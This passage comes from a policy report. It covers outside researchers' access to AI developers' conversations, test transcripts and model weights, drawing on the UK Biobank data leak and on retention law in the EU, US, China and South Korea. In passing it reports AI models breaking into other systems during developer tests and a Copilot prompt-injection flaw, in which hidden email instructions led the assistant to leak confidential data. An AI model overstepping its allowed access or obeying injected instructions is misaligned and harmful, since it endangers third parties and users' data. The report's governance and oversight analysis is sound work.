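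The government initially named three Chinese hospitals with approved projects, but the investigation soon led to others. At Second Xiangya Hospital, a postgraduate who wasn't registered on the project had used a colleague's login. At Tongji Hospital, which wasn't among the first three, a temporary employee had done much the same. The remaining listing was still unexplained in June. It showed participant codes issued to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, but its dataset matched one supplied to a different project, led by a hospital in Shanghai. UK Biobank had to rely heavily on the institutions' own accounts. It believes nobody bought the data, although its contractor obtained an extract from one listing, so others could have done the same.

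None of this required hacking. From 2012 to 2024, approved researchers downloaded the data directly, for more than 4,000 projects. In mid-2024 UK Biobank moved most research to an online platform and blocked downloads of the original files. Researchers could still download their results, but nobody checked those files for participants' records. UK Biobank believes the people responsible altered the records slightly and exported them as results.

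UK Biobank already knew about this gap. In 2025 it had agreed with the government and NHS England to keep family doctors' records off the platform until it could check what researchers took out. It left the other health data on the platform in the meantime. It was buying an automated checking system, partly because it estimated manual checks would require more than 80 full-time staff.

UK Biobank nominally followed the Five Safes, a widely used framework that calls for safe data, projects, people, settings and outputs. But it treated a contract with security requirements as "safe settings" and staff review of researchers' publications as "safe outputs". Neither would stop someone who planned to sell the data and publish nothing. In March 2026, the campaign group medConfidential complained in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* that "safeguards promised in theory are undermined in practice".

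### Approval doesn't control a downloaded file

UK Biobank's access committee could judge an institution's record and a project's purpose, but it couldn't see who was using a login. Once a file had been downloaded, UK Biobank relied on the institution to follow its contract. About 700 institutions had failed to confirm that they deleted downloaded data after their contracts ended. Some may well have deleted it, but UK Biobank couldn't tell.

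Honest researchers have accidentally leaked data too. Journals often ask researchers to publish their computer code, and some uploaded participants' records along with it. Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* describes a Guardian investigation from March 2026 that found dozens of such exposures. One file contained hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 people. With a volunteer's permission, a reporter found that person's hospital records using only their month and year of birth and details of a major operation.

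UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, replied in *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins* (2026) that there was no evidence of anyone being "unwillingly identified". That may be true, but someone who identified a participant from a leaked file would have little reason to report it. The volunteer's cooperation also doesn't make the test unrealistic, because a relative, colleague or former partner might know the same facts.

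In a secure research environment, researchers analyse the data on computers that the archive controls, and staff or software check everything the researchers take out. A dishonest researcher could still photograph the screen, but couldn't easily take half a million records. UK Biobank's platform had the controlled computers but not the checks on what researchers took out.

A limit on file sizes, one of UK Biobank's first responses, would protect model weights better than conversations. A researcher allowed to take out 100 megabytes a day would need about 55 years to smuggle out a two-terabyte model. But at 10 kilobytes per message, as assumed earlier, the same researcher could take out 10,000 messages a day, so someone has to read what leaves a conversation archive. UK Biobank needed so many checkers because it served more than 28,000 researchers, or about 360 per checker. An AI archive with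 a few hundred researchers might need only a few checkers, even though text takes longer to check than tables.

The Oversight Committee made nine recommendations, including checking everything researchers take off the platform, auditing whether institutions have deleted old downloads, creating a dedicated security team and reviewing the whole access process. It said the board should hear of a serious incident within 24 hours, rather than the week it took in April. The committee also wants new research on re-identification that takes the latest AI models into account.

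This committee was part of UK Biobank's own board, although BioNews' *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026) called it independent. Its five members included the chair of the access committee, whose procedures were under review, and its secretary was UK Biobank's top lawyer. An outside risk expert advised it, and the committee's report is quite frank, but an AI archive should have outsiders investigate its failures.

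The closure hurt researchers who had done nothing wrong, and some reported that it threatened their thesis deadlines. In *UKB-RAP* (2026), Collins planned to reopen the platform in phases from September, with no downloads at first. Only researchers and institutions that had met their obligations, including deleting old data, would regain access. But Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported that on 22 October UK Biobank was still waiting for official approval. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites users to a meeting on 16 December about a "staged reopening". An archive can avoid a shutdown like this by setting up checks on data exports before it opens.

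### How outsiders reach AI developers' records now

AI developers have no equivalent of UK Biobank's open application process. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024), Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre complained that leading companies' terms of service banned much independent safety research even on public chatbots. Researchers risked losing their accounts or being sued. Much of the research came from groups with direct connections to the companies, and access to internal records still goes largely to such groups.

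In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had employee-like access, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

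These are improvements, and people working inside a company can notice problems that an outside applicant wouldn't know to ask about. But the comparison with bank examiners overstates the assessors' independence, because a regulator appoints bank examiners, while Anthropic and OpenAI each chose their own assessors. An assessor who hopes to keep that access has some reason to be tactful, even if nobody asks for a favourable report. Most university researchers, doctors and journalists have no way to get access.

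Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a regulator decides which researchers get access. Since October 2025, researchers have been able to use Article 40 to request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to public health. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. The regulator in the country where the platform is based approves them. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes to the request if it doesn't have the data or if access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, and it must suggest an alternative.

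This right covers some chatbots, but only indirectly. The Act's strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly EU users that the European Commission has designated. X is one of them, so a researcher could in principle ask it for data about the effects of its built-in Grok features, which the Commission began investigating in January 2026. These rules cover a standalone chatbot only if the Commission designates it. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, and the Commission was considering a designation early in 2026. A designation limited to search might not cover a conversation about medication in which ChatGPT never searches the web. Article 40 gives researchers access to data but no clear right to run a retired model.

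| Route | Who chooses the researchers | What they can use | Who can restrict publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Employee-like access for six people | Anthropic, through narrow redactions |
| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI | Records within an agreed scope | OpenAI, through redactions and requests for delay |
| Digital Services Act | A national regulator | Data relevant to systemic risks | Researchers must publish their results free of charge, while protecting confidential information |
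| UK Biobank | Its staff and access committee | Health data for an approved project | Nobody needs to approve a paper, but it can't include individual records |

### A design for an AI access committee

An AI access committee might have nine voting members: three AI researchers, a statistician, a doctor or social scientist, a security specialist, a privacy lawyer and two members of the public who use chatbots. Our Future Health, a British health study, already has public representatives alongside experts on its access board (*Apply to access the data*). Developers' staff could advise the committee on technical matters but shouldn't vote.

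Conflicts of interest will be common because many AI safety experts have worked for the big developers or received money from them. Excluding all of them would leave too few people who understand the material. Committee members could instead publish their income and shareholdings, and sit out discussions of any company that has paid them in the past three years or of its direct competitors.

The committee would ask whether the applicants can answer their research question using the archive, whether less sensitive material would be enough, and whether they have the skills for the work. It would also consider whether the results might help attackers more than defenders. It should not be able to refuse a study because the findings might embarrass a developer.

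UK Biobank tries to maximise access, which is a good aim for test transcripts but a poor one for conversations. The Biobank treats permission to contact participants as a limited resource, like blood samples, because volunteers will tolerate only so many requests. Users' privacy is similar, because although copying a conversation doesn't use it up, each new team that reads it intrudes further and adds another chance of a leak.

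| Material | Who approves access | How researchers use it | What can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test transcripts more than two years old | Staff | In the secure environment, or published after a security check | Most of the text |
| Recent test transcripts | Three committee members | In the secure environment | Findings and checked excerpts |
| User conversations | The full committee | In the secure environment, with no web access | Counts, general patterns and newly written test prompts |
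| Weights | The full committee, with the security specialist's agreement | Researchers submit experiments and the archive's engineers run them | Results, within a daily size limit |

UK Biobank gives each approved project its own random codes for the same participants, which let staff trace leaked screenshots to particular projects. The committee should copy this precaution by having the AI archive give each project its own codes for the same conversations. The codes can't identify the person who leaked the data, so every researcher also needs a separate login, and the archive should watch for signs of login sharing.

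Researchers should have the right to publish, and a duty to do so even if they find nothing. The developer would see the draft two weeks before publication and could ask the committee to remove a trade secret or delay details of a flaw that attackers could use. The committee would decide, delays would normally last no more than 90 days, and the paper would mark any redactions. The archive would also publish a short summary of every application, including refused ones, so that outsiders could see whether critics of a particular company kept getting turned down.

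Appeals should go to a separate panel, unlike at UK Biobank, where applicants appeal to the people who refused them or to those people's superiors. Both applicants and developers could appeal, and the panel would have 30 days to decide.

Penalties need to apply to individuals as well as institutions. UK Biobank's contract puts no direct responsibility on the lead researcher, and banning a whole hospital punishes many people who did nothing wrong. A law could make it an offence to sell archived conversations or to try to identify the people in them. The researcher's institution would lose access until it had shown how the breach happened and fixed the cause. Anyone who lent out a login would lose access for several years. Developers should also be fined if they miss deadlines or withhold records. None of these penalties is easy to enforce abroad, so foreign researchers should work under the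 same exit checks as everyone else.

### One application from start to finish

Suppose doctors in Glasgow have treated three people who took too much of a medicine on the advice of a health app. The app used a model that its developer has since retired. The doctors ask the archive for every conversation about doses and a copy of the model's weights. To warn the app's users, they also ask for contact details. One of the doctors also advises a rival AI company.

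A committee member who owns shares in the developer leaves the room. The others refuse to hand over the weights because the doctors only need the model's answers to their questions. They also withhold the contact details and bar the rival's adviser from seeing the confidential material. They approve the rest, provided the doctors start with a small set of conversations.

The archive holds a random 1% of conversations. Its staff search for advice about this medicine and find 30 cases in which the dose was much too high, which suggests about 3,000 cases overall. The doctors read those 30 in the secure environment, along with 120 ordinary conversations about the medicine. The user had given their weight in stones and pounds in 26 of the 30 bad cases and six of the 120 ordinary ones.

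The doctors then write 200 questions about invented patients, half giving the patient's weight in stones and half in kilograms, and the archive's engineers ask the old model each question 50 times. The model recommends a dangerous dose in 40% of its answers to the questions in stones and almost none of the others. The engineers also test the developer's current model and find the same fault in 5% of its answers to the questions in stones. The archive reports the results to the developer and the regulator that day.

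The developer has to warn the users it can still trace and put a general notice in the app for the rest. It asks for a 90-day delay before the doctors publish, but the committee allows only the usual two weeks, because patients are at risk and the fault is of little use to attackers. The committee does agree to remove two sentences about the app's confidential instructions. The test questions are released with the paper for any developer to use, but the conversations stay in the archive.

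All these numbers are invented. The doctors were lucky that the fault was fairly common. If the sample had contained no cases, the committee could still have approved the experiments on the old model, with questions based on what the three patients remembered.

### Developer, regulator or independent trust?

Developers could decide on access fastest, because they know the records and already have to protect the weights from theft. But they would be choosing who investigates them, and it would be hard to tell whether they had refused a researcher for security reasons or to avoid embarrassment. Developers should keep their embedded assessors, who can respond to a problem within days, but they shouldn't have the final say on access for other researchers.

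A regulator can compel developers to cooperate, and it answers to the public through courts and elected officials. But it would be tempted to use the archive to look for violations or to meet requests from other parts of government. Users might then trust the archive less, and developers might record as little as the law allowed. Ministers could also pressure the regulator to refuse applications from researchers they disliked.

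An independent trust would have less reason to protect either a company or a minister, but it could still fail. UK Biobank is a charity, and it left a known gap open while thousands of researchers used its platform. If funders judge a trust by how many studies it supports, it may neglect the controls that slow research down. It could also come to depend on developers for money and technical help.

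The best arrangement is probably a trust that decides on researchers' applications, backed by a law that makes developers comply. A regulator would audit the trust and punish breaches, but could not choose researchers or browse conversations. Its auditors could plant fake conversations in the archive and try to smuggle them out. A similar test would have exposed UK Biobank's weakness before anyone listed its data for sale. All large developers would have to fund the trust through a levy, so that none could threaten to withdraw its funding after a critical study.

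A trust would take time to set up, but in the meantime someone other than the developer could at least choose the embedded assessors. The September 2026 memo *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a body that would accredit evaluators, help to fund them and mediate their assignment to audits. This would make the embedded assessors more like bank examiners, but it wouldn't help the doctors in Glasgow, who need a way to apply for access themselves.

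## What must developers keep or delete under current law?

A trust could only give researchers access to material that developers still had. Current law mostly requires developers to keep documents about their models. Europe's main rule on logs won't apply until December 2027, and privacy law often pushes companies to delete conversations sooner.

The table lists the main rules. "High-risk" is a category in the European Union's AI Act that includes systems used in hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. The EU Code of Practice is voluntary, and companies can follow it to show that they comply with the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

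| Rule | Who is bound | What they keep | For how long | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Providers and professional users of high-risk systems | Automatic logs of events | At least 6 months | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 18 | Providers of high-risk systems | Technical and quality documents | 10 years | Same dates |
| EU Code of Practice, Measure 9.4 | Companies that signed | Documents on serious incidents | At least 5 years | Yes, voluntary |
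| EU Code of Practice, Measure 10.1 | Companies that signed | Descriptions of the model, its tests and its safeguards | At least 10 years | Yes, voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Unredacted text of safety documents published with redactions | 5 years | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | Safety frameworks and incident reports | No period for logs or weights | From 1 January 2027 |
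| China's Cybersecurity Law | Network operators | Network logs | At least 6 months | Yes |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Operators of "high-impact" AI | Documents on safety measures | No period in the Act itself | Yes |
| UK AI cyber security code | Organisations that choose to follow it | Logs of system and user actions | No period | Yes, voluntary |

### Europe's six-month rule for logs

Article 12 of the AI Act, in the amended text given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider (the company that puts the system on the market under its own name) to keep these logs for at least six months if it controls them. Article 26 places the same duty on deployers (the organisations that use the system in their work). A hospital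 and the company that sold it a diagnostic system, for example, might each hold part of the record.

The retention period must suit the system's purpose and last at least six months, so a regulator could argue that a medical system needs longer. The six-month minimum does not apply if other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

The events that Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record aren't necessarily full conversations. For remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd, the article lists what the system must record, including the start and end of each use and the input that produced a match. For other high-risk systems, it requires only records of events relevant to certain purposes, such as identifying risks and monitoring the product after release. A company might record that a model answered a question at 10:42 and that no filter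 was triggered, but not the question itself. An authority might reject such a limited log, but the article doesn't clearly rule it out, and researchers couldn't use it to rerun the interaction.

These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the start date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). Systems already on the market by the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

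The Commission could also narrow the duties for some products. By August 2027, it must specify where existing product law already gives equal or better protection. In those cases, it can limit requirements, including those for logging and record-keeping.

The health app that gave wrong dosing advice in the autumn of 2025 would probably count as a medical device, so the logging rule would apply to apps like it only from August 2028. Even if the rule had applied at the time, the minimum period for keeping logs would have ended in the spring of 2026, before the doctor noticed the pattern in January 2027. The duty would also have fallen on the app's maker and any clinic using the app, not on the developer of the underlying model. The rule probably wouldn't have protected patients who asked ChatGPT directly, because a general chatbot isn't usually a high-risk system.

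Article 18 sets a much longer period, requiring providers to keep technical documentation, quality-management records and similar papers for ten years after a high-risk system goes on the market. Each member state must also decide how these documents will stay available if the provider goes bankrupt or closes. The American rule for diagnostic laboratories that close is similar, but it requires them to preserve tissue as well as paperwork.

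### What the Code of Practice preserves

General-purpose models have their own rules, which have applied since August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta declined, so it must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

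The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) warns that information about a serious incident "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company hears of it. It concludes that companies need ways to track and document relevant information beforehand. Yet the Code's two main retention periods are for documents.

Measure 9.4 requires companies to keep documentation of what they gather about serious incidents for at least five years. This includes the chain of events, a description of the available evidence and an analysis of the cause, with the inputs used and a description of the outputs that led to the harm. On a generous reading, it also includes any transcripts that staff collected while investigating. But the requirement covers only what the company gathered, so it doesn't preserve conversations deleted before anyone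 reported a problem. In the dosing case, the developer would have to explain the cause only to the best of its knowledge, and by January 2027 it might know little.

Measure 10.1 requires companies to describe in detail the model's architecture, its evaluations and results, its safeguards, and how it fits into larger systems, and to keep these descriptions for at least ten years after release. The Future of Life Institute describes a similar ten-year rule in the Code's transparency chapter, for a standard form that includes the model's size, training data and energy use. These documents would help an investigator understand an old model, but testing how it answers 200 questions about medication would require the model itself.

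A few test transcripts reach the regulator. Before releasing a model, a company must send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The report must also include any runs that materially affected the company's understanding of a risk, and the AI Office can ask for more random samples later. Five samples are enough to check how a test worked but far too few to find a rare failure. In Anthropic's first search, about one run in 23,500 contained a break-in, so five random runs would have had roughly a 1 in 4,700 chance of including one.

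Measure 3.5 gives outside evaluators free access to models, with three parts:

- the most capable version on the market, judged by the risk in question;
- that version's written reasoning, if available;
- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards.

Companies can't normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. There is an exception for models that are about as safe as an established reference model, or safer. More importantly for retrospective studies, the measure is part of post-market monitoring, which ends, under the Code, when the company retires the model, so it gives nobody a right to test a retired model.

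The Code may even encourage companies to delete old weights. A company must protect a model against theft until it publishes the weights or securely deletes them, unless a model that anyone can download is already more capable. Deletion is therefore a simple way to end an expensive security duty. Deleting a dangerous model that nobody needs is sensible, but the Code doesn't require anyone to check whether researchers still need a model before it is deleted.

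### The United States, China and South Korea

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Kodama and Chen explain that it covers companies that have trained, or begun training, a model using at least 10^26 computing operations, with stricter duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. These larger companies must publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI. All covered companies must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A company that removes sensitive passages from a document before publishing it must keep the full text for five years, but the Act has no comparable rule for logs or weights.

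California law could still make a retention promise binding, because the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. If Anthropic included its promise to preserve released models in its framework, the state could fine it for breaking that promise. However, the risk of a fine also gives companies a reason to leave such promises out.

OpenAI's July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face fell outside SB 53's disclosure rules. In August the company asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The legislative session was in its last days, and it wasn't clear that the changes could pass in time. Even if they did, a developer could monitor a test as it ran and delete the transcript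 the next day, so the proposal would also need a retention period.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and requires more detailed safety frameworks than California's law, but Kodama and Chen consider the two laws otherwise quite similar.

At the federal level, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. Those standards would suit retention terms, since auditors need records to check.

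Since 2017, China's Cybersecurity Law has required network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. Labelling rules in force since September 2025 require a provider that gives a user AI-generated content without a visible label to record who received it and keep that record for at least six months. Neither rule clearly covers the full text of a conversation. China's 2023 measures on generative AI forbid providers from unlawfully retaining prompts that could identify a user.

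South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires operators of high-impact systems to keep documents showing what they did to make those systems safe and reliable. Like the Code's retention measures, the Act preserves an account of the safety work but not the material a researcher would need to check that work.

### Rules that push towards deletion

Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a company may collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, a principle called data minimisation. It may keep the data in identifiable form only for as long as that purpose requires. Users can also ask the company to erase their data, for example after withdrawing their consent. The AI Act leaves these rules in place.

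Article 5 allows a company to keep personal data longer if it does so solely for scientific research, and Article 17 allows it to refuse an erasure request if erasing the data would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it. In return, Article 89 requires researchers to use no more personal data than they need, replace names with codes where they can, and work with data that doesn't identify anyone if that would serve the purpose. The company also needs a legal basis for holding the data, and the conditions are stricter for health information.

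Research by companies can qualify for the exemption, because the GDPR's explanatory text includes privately funded work. But the exemption fits a defined study better than an archive of conversations that might be useful one day, because it is hard to show that an unknown study needs a particular record. It is also stronger for conversations that are hard to replace. If only five contain a particular dosing error, erasing one could seriously damage the research. An ordinary conversation kept for comparison is easy to replace, so its author has a much stronger claim to have it erased.

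If EU or member-state law required developers to keep conversations, users couldn't insist on having them erased. A Californian law wouldn't count, so an American retention duty could require a developer to keep conversations that EU law obliges it to erase, unless the duty excluded European users.

The penalties also encourage deletion. Breaking the GDPR's basic principles can cost a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A developer that deletes an ordinary chat before researchers can study it usually faces no penalty, so a cautious lawyer will recommend a shorter retention period.

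The Digital Omnibus added another deletion rule. Developers of any AI model may now, in exceptional cases, use sensitive personal data, such as information about health or ethnicity, if they strictly need it to find and correct certain harmful biases. They can't let other parties access the data, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Someone who later suspected the correction had failed would need new data to check.

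California is one of the US states that give people a right to have their data deleted. Its privacy law also has a research exception, but only for public or peer-reviewed research to which the consumer has given informed consent. A separate exception lets companies keep information they need to find and repair errors in a product. That could cover the dosing conversations once someone had noticed the fault, but it is a weak basis for keeping millions of chats that show no sign of a fault. Unlike the GDPR, California's law would give way to a state law that required companies to keep data.

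Regulators sometimes order companies to delete models as well. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, made the photo-storage company Everalbum delete facial recognition models it had built with its users' pictures, so that it would not profit from data it had misused. A similar order against a large language model's developer would also destroy the best evidence of what the model had learned, unless the order allowed a sealed copy for research.

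The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) has the same conflict within a single voluntary document. It tells organisations that run AI systems to log system and user actions so they can investigate incidents. Developers should also keep a record of changes to background instructions, and must publish cryptographic fingerprints of model components they share. But the code tells organisations that decommission a model to securely delete "applicable data and configuration details", which include much of what an investigator would need to rerun the model faithfully.

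The word "applicable" leaves some room to keep them, and the code doesn't expressly require anyone to delete a decommissioned model's weights. But under its rule on transfers, an organisation that transfers or shares ownership of a model is supposed to securely dispose of it, to stop security problems from spreading between systems. A developer that wanted to deposit a copy with a research archive and keep its own would need an exception.

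### What regulators can demand after an incident

The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office the power to order a company to retain all data and documents that the Office considers necessary to assess compliance with the AI Act. A company that disobeys can be fined. The power covers products such as ChatGPT, where the same company makes both the model and the service, but generally not apps that other businesses have built on the model. Inspectors can also enter offices in the EU, copy data and seal records, but these powers are less useful if the servers are in the United States.

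Like the order a New York court gave OpenAI in 2025, such an order can't recover anything the company deleted before the regulator knew what to ask for. The AI Office may use the information it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, so the order doesn't create an archive for independent researchers.

The European Commission has separate powers over the models themselves. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand access to a general-purpose model for an evaluation, including the model's weights, source code and the machines that run it. The Commission can ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have, and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. To keep an evaluation confidential, it can also make the developer switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. The evaluators would then have to keep their own transcripts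 for anyone to be able to recheck their findings.

The Commission can order interim measures before it opens a case, but only if it finds an apparent breach of the Act and an urgent risk of serious damage. The regulation's only example of such a measure is keeping a model off the market, but an order not to erase weights might also qualify.

The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026. According to another version of the text, the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the Commission has up to five years after a breach to fine a developer, and a request for information or access restarts that period. The developer has no duty to keep logs for that long. Under the usual 30-day terms for business customers, most conversations would be deleted before 2% of the five years had passed.

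American regulators face the same difficulty. The FTC confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. The agency sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios. A company that knows about such an investigation must stop deleting relevant records, and deliberately destroying them can be a crime. But it commits no offence by following an ordinary deletion schedule before it learns of the investigation.

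### Are internal tests exempt from the AI Act?

Euronews reported in October that the European Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month. Some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemptions cover the tests in which the models broke into other systems.

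Article 2(6) excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, which is unlikely to cover a commercial model such as Claude Opus 4.7. Article 2(8) is more likely to help the companies because it excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. This seems to cover two of the four models in Anthropic's incidents, the early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 and the internal research model. It would not cover a test of a model that customers could already use.

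The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. A regulator could argue that a test became real-world testing when Claude reached the open internet and attacked a real company. Anthropic could reply that it meant to run a simulation, and that the Act defines real-world testing as a way of gathering data outside a laboratory or simulated environment, which suggests the testing has to be planned. Both arguments are reasonable, and no court appears to have decided between them.

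The Code of Practice makes the exemption less useful to companies that signed it, because they agreed to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including before release. Even if the Act doesn't regulate a particular test, a developer that later sells the model still has to assess the model's risks, and it could hardly do that honestly while ignoring a break-in. The exemption is strongest for a model that never goes on sale, but other EU law, including data protection law, still applies to the testing.

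This dispute affects whether the Commission can investigate and fine the companies, but it makes little difference to what they must keep. Even if the Act fully covers internal tests, neither it nor the Code requires a developer to store all the transcripts, so Anthropic could have deleted the January transcript in February without violating either.

### The missing rule for weights

Europe's logging rule, once it begins, will give user conversations some protection from deletion, at least in high-risk systems whose logs include the text. The AI Office already receives a small number of test transcripts. None of these laws or codes requires a developer to preserve a model's weights.

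Under the Code, for example, OpenAI has to keep a detailed description of the 7 August 2025 version of GPT-5 until at least August 2035. But it could erase the weights the day after the model shuts down on 11 December 2026, unless an investigation or court order required it to keep them. If it did, and the doctor reported the dosing errors a month later, the Commission could demand access to the model, but OpenAI could no longer provide it.

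## Should regulators require retention, and in what form?

On 23 July 2026, Representative Ted Lieu introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to restrict or shut down a model after a serious incident. The developer would then have to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the data a system automatically records about its own operation. Disobeying could cost the developer up to $20 million a day.

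But the duty would start only when the developer received the order, so it couldn't save anything already deleted. The bill's definition of an incident also leaves out "structured testing", so it would probably exclude all the break-ins Anthropic found. Wrong dosing advice would probably count only if it killed at least ten people or caused $100 million in damage. The bill doesn't set a period for keeping the weights.

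Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, introduced two days earlier, comes closer to requiring a deposit. At least 21 days before release, a developer would have to give a National Security Agency centre access to the model's weights, configuration files and the software needed to run it. An archive would need almost the same materials, but the access clause doesn't require anyone to keep a copy.

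The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would mostly preserve paperwork, requiring large developers to keep each annual audit report for as long as they deploy a frontier model, plus five years. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office mentions no duty to keep weights or logs. Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give developers seven days to report dangerous behaviour but wouldn't require them to keep the underlying records. None of these four bills appears to create a standing duty to keep weights, test transcripts and conversations. Any that haven't passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse.

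Researchers have gone further on logs. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) recommend that developers store complete inputs and outputs for a default period and extend that period when an investigation needs more time. They suggest longer storage where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, even if nobody has reported one. Their examples include agents that help with financial decisions, can buy things through a user's accounts, or come across material about weapons. They don't say how long the default period should be or how long developers should keep the weights.

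Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* why a retention period is hard to set. Developers, cloud companies and app makers may each hold part of the evidence, and nobody can be sure which details will matter later. Fuller logs make an incident easier to trace but put more private information at risk. The paper leaves this tradeoff as an open problem.

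### Five possible rules

| Option | What the developer has to do | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary promise | Keep whatever it has promised to keep, until it changes its policy or closes | Anthropic's promise to preserve weights |
| Documents only | Keep descriptions of models, tests and incidents | FRONTIER Act |
| Triggered preservation | Stop deleting relevant material after a serious incident, and store the weights when a model retires | Kill Switch Act, for incidents only |
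| Standing duty | Keep weights, test transcripts and sampled conversations from the day they exist, each for a fixed period | Ezell and colleagues, for logs |
| Independent deposit | Also send copies to an outside archive on a fixed schedule | Warner's bill, for access before release |

The standing duty would apply only to the largest developers, with separate terms for weights, transcripts and conversations because their risks differ so much.

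Regulators have been discussing requirements to keep documents longer than requirements to keep models or logs. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposed national registers that would list each frontier model's size, training data, test results and safeguards. Developers who failed to register would be fined a percentage of their annual turnover. A register would help investigators find out which models existed, but it wouldn't contain the models themselves.

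Public documents can leave the cause of an AI failure unclear, as with a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Attackers could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public advisories whether the assistant had misidentified the instructions as the user's own or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Those faults might need different repairs, and an investigator would need the logs and the model's written reasoning to determine which one occurred.

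A retention rule triggered by incidents depends on how it defines "incident". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, there is still no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident. The FRONTIER Act uses a broader definition than the Kill Switch Act. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require no harm, as the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act* points out. A broader definition saves more evidence, but only after somebody notices that an incident has happened.

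Retirement is a much clearer trigger. Everyone knows the date in advance, and the developer only has to move the weights into storage instead of erasing them.

### The case for compulsion

A developer holds most of the evidence of its own failures, and keeping that evidence can be expensive because it may be used against the developer in court. If an archive of transcripts has a 1% chance each year of supplying the decisive evidence in a $1 billion lawsuit, the expected legal cost of keeping it is $10 million a year. Some developers would still keep their records, because records can also clear a company and deleting them looks bad. But a lawyer who considers only the expected cost will recommend a short retention period, even if research using the records would be worth far more to the public.

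A developer that keeps more data than its competitors may also lose customers. Anthropic feared this when it ended zero retention for its strongest models, and it partly relented within weeks. A rule that applied to every large developer would remove much of that disadvantage.

Promises also depend on who runs the company. A new owner, or managers of a company short of money, could abandon Anthropic's promise to keep the weights of its released models.

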